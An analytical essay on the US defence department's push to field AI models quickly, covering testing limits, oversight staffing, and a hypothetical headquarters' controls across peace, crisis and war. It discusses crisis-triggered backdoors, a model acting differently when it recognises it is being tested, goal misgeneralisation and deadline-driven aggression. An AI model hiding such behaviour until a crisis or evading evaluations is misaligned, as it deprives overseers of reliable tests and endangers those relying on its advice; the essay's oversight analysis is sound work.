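In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models having unintended goals). He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the possible barriers.

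An episode from 1962 supports him. American intelligence had photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. O'Brien recounts that analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963. So during the missile crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without using strong evidence that the warheads were there. Software that connected the photographs in time would have been worth some risk. Delay also leaves staff with weaker models and gives them more reason to use unapproved ones. CNAS calls the strategy's urgency appropriate, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

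The department can already adopt new models much faster than Hegseth asked. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

Such speed leaves little time for testing. Suppose ten officers each judge a new model's answers for eight hours a day, at five minutes per answer. Together they can judge 3,840 answers in four days and 28,800 in 30. If they find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,300 after four days and 1 in 9,600 after 30. Both bounds apply only to the kinds of situation the officers tried.

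The department is also short of people to do this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Congress's auditors want the department to fix these staffing problems, partly because troops adopt a system more quickly if they trust it.

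The instruction to judge risks as if at war is the weakest part of the strategy. Suppose that each day without a new model causes a loss of *g* through worse decisions, and that *d* more days of testing would prevent an expected loss of *L*. Waiting is worthwhile if *L* > *g* × *d*. In peacetime *g* is usually small, so a delay for testing does the least harm then. An official who uses the wartime value of *g* in peacetime may reject tests that are worth the wait. Hegseth could answer that staff need months of practice with a tool before a war, which is a good reason to introduce models early but a weaker one for installing every new version within 30 days.

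Another of his orders could do harm on the "always" side. It subjects exercises that make no meaningful use of AI to a funding review, which discourages headquarters from practicing without a model. They need that practice in case their model fails.

In June President Trump set a more balanced standard. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for faster adoption, but it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Robust" includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was intended for. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless describes the memorandum as putting speed first. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, gave separate assessments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen thought the memorandum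 required speed and safeguards together, and the text supports him. Horowitz doubted that people would trust this administration to carry it out, and the empty oversight posts give them some reason not to.

### When the crisis is the trigger

When Pakistan hands an assembled warhead to a field commander, the warhead works as it did in peacetime, and the added danger comes from the people who hold it and the confusion around them. A language model with a hidden conditional behaviour, however, may itself start to behave differently when a crisis begins.

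The trigger could be a declared alert, a deadline or the name of an enemy unit that reports mention only when it moves. An attacker would have good reason to choose such a trigger, because the backdoor would stay inactive until the advice mattered. A model's behaviour could also change in a crisis without an attacker. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended war games and much more aggressive in those with a deadline. CNAS describes a simpler program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, which no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed.

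A good peacetime record is no evidence against a backdoor that only a crisis would trigger. If an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has one, two years of sound answers in peacetime should leave that estimate at 1%. But the staff will probably trust the model more after two good years, and may ask to drop some of the checks.

Suppose that in peacetime one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger for a bad answer, staff send 500 prompts a day, and reviewers miss 5% of bad answers. A bad answer then gets past them about once in 11 years. If the trigger is language used in a crisis, half the prompts may contain it as soon as a crisis begins. Reviewers would then miss about 12 bad answers a day at the same 5% rate, or 50 if they were hurried and missed 20%. Someone might notice the change, unless each answer was only slightly slanted.

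Realistic crisis exercises are less useful as a remedy if the model recognises that it is in one. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time in some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. An exercise with invented countries and a neat starting time might therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a real crisis.

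Keeping every peacetime restriction in a crisis would not solve the problem either, because staff would look for workarounds. A headquarters has to decide which restrictions to relax, and it can do that more carefully before the crisis starts.

### An illustration: one headquarters in three stages

In the invented deployment described here, a regional headquarters uses a model to draft options, such as which ships to move or whether to fire warning shots, but the model can't send orders. Real headquarters use similar tools. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used Claude through a platform called Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury.

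| | Peace | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reports from the headquarters' own region | Neighbouring regions as well | Whatever still arrives |
| Tools | Search | Search, and a calculator for fuel and distance | Search |
| Checks | Two officers, about an hour | Two officers, about 20 minutes | One officer for defensive moves, two for any use of force |
| Fallback | One day a week without the model | Three planners also draft options by hand | The planners' drafts and standing plans |
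| Who may change the settings | Two approvers, one from outside the headquarters | The commander and a technical officer, from a prepared list | The same two or their deputies, for 24 hours at a time |
| Likelier failure | Slow help, and workarounds | A hidden trigger changes the advice | The staff lose the model or a checker |

**In peacetime** the headquarters can be strict. It runs each new version beside the old one for 60 days before relying on it, which would break Hegseth's 30-day rule. It also writes the list of changes that the commander may make later. The more likely failure is a small one on the "always" side. A planner who has 20 minutes and faces an hour of checks may paste the reports into a chatbot on a phone. The headquarters therefore records every request that it refused or answered late, because workarounds will probably begin with those requests.

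The crisis begins when a neighbour's fleet leaves port. The commander and the technical officer give the model access to reports from the south, a change that is on the list. A planner asks them to let the model send instructions to patrol aircraft too. They refuse, because that is not on the list and nobody has tested it. They also keep the current version of the model unless a new one repairs a fault they have seen. The headquarters brings in more officers to speed up the checks, and two people still read each draft.

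A "never" failure is more likely in a crisis than at any time in peace, because the model may be exposed to its trigger for the first time. The commander can look for signs of one by comparing the model's choices with those of the planners who work by hand. In exercises, the planners' first choice differed from the model's in 20% of cases. If the two differ in seven of the first ten decisions of the crisis, the chance of at least that many disagreements at the old rate is less than 1 in 1,000. The cause might be a backdoor, tired planners or a crisis unlike any of the exercises. The commander should stop relying on the model's ranking of the options until someone finds the cause.

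**War** comes when missiles hit the headquarters, killing several officers and cutting the link to the capital. Too few people remain to check every draft twice, so the headquarters also limits the model by taking away its calculator. One officer may approve options that only move or protect the headquarters' own forces, but any option to use force still needs two readers. If the commander and the technical officer are both out of reach for 30 minutes, their deputies may change the model's settings. This is a form of predelegation that covers the model but no weapons.

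The "always" side is now weaker. The model may not restart without its key server, or the second reader may be dead when the commander needs to strike a missile battery before it fires again. The commander could then act on the standing plans, which nobody has updated since the morning. Letting one officer approve a strike would avoid the delay but remove a check on a model whose behaviour in war nobody has seen. The prepared list may also be wrong about the war, as the American instructions of 1968 might have been.

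Each wartime change ends after 24 hours unless two people renew it. Feaver and Geers warn that civilian leaders would struggle to take back predelegated authority in a fast-moving crisis, even after communications returned. The headquarters may face a similar problem after a ceasefire, when staff who have worked for weeks with wider data and faster checks are told to wait an hour again.
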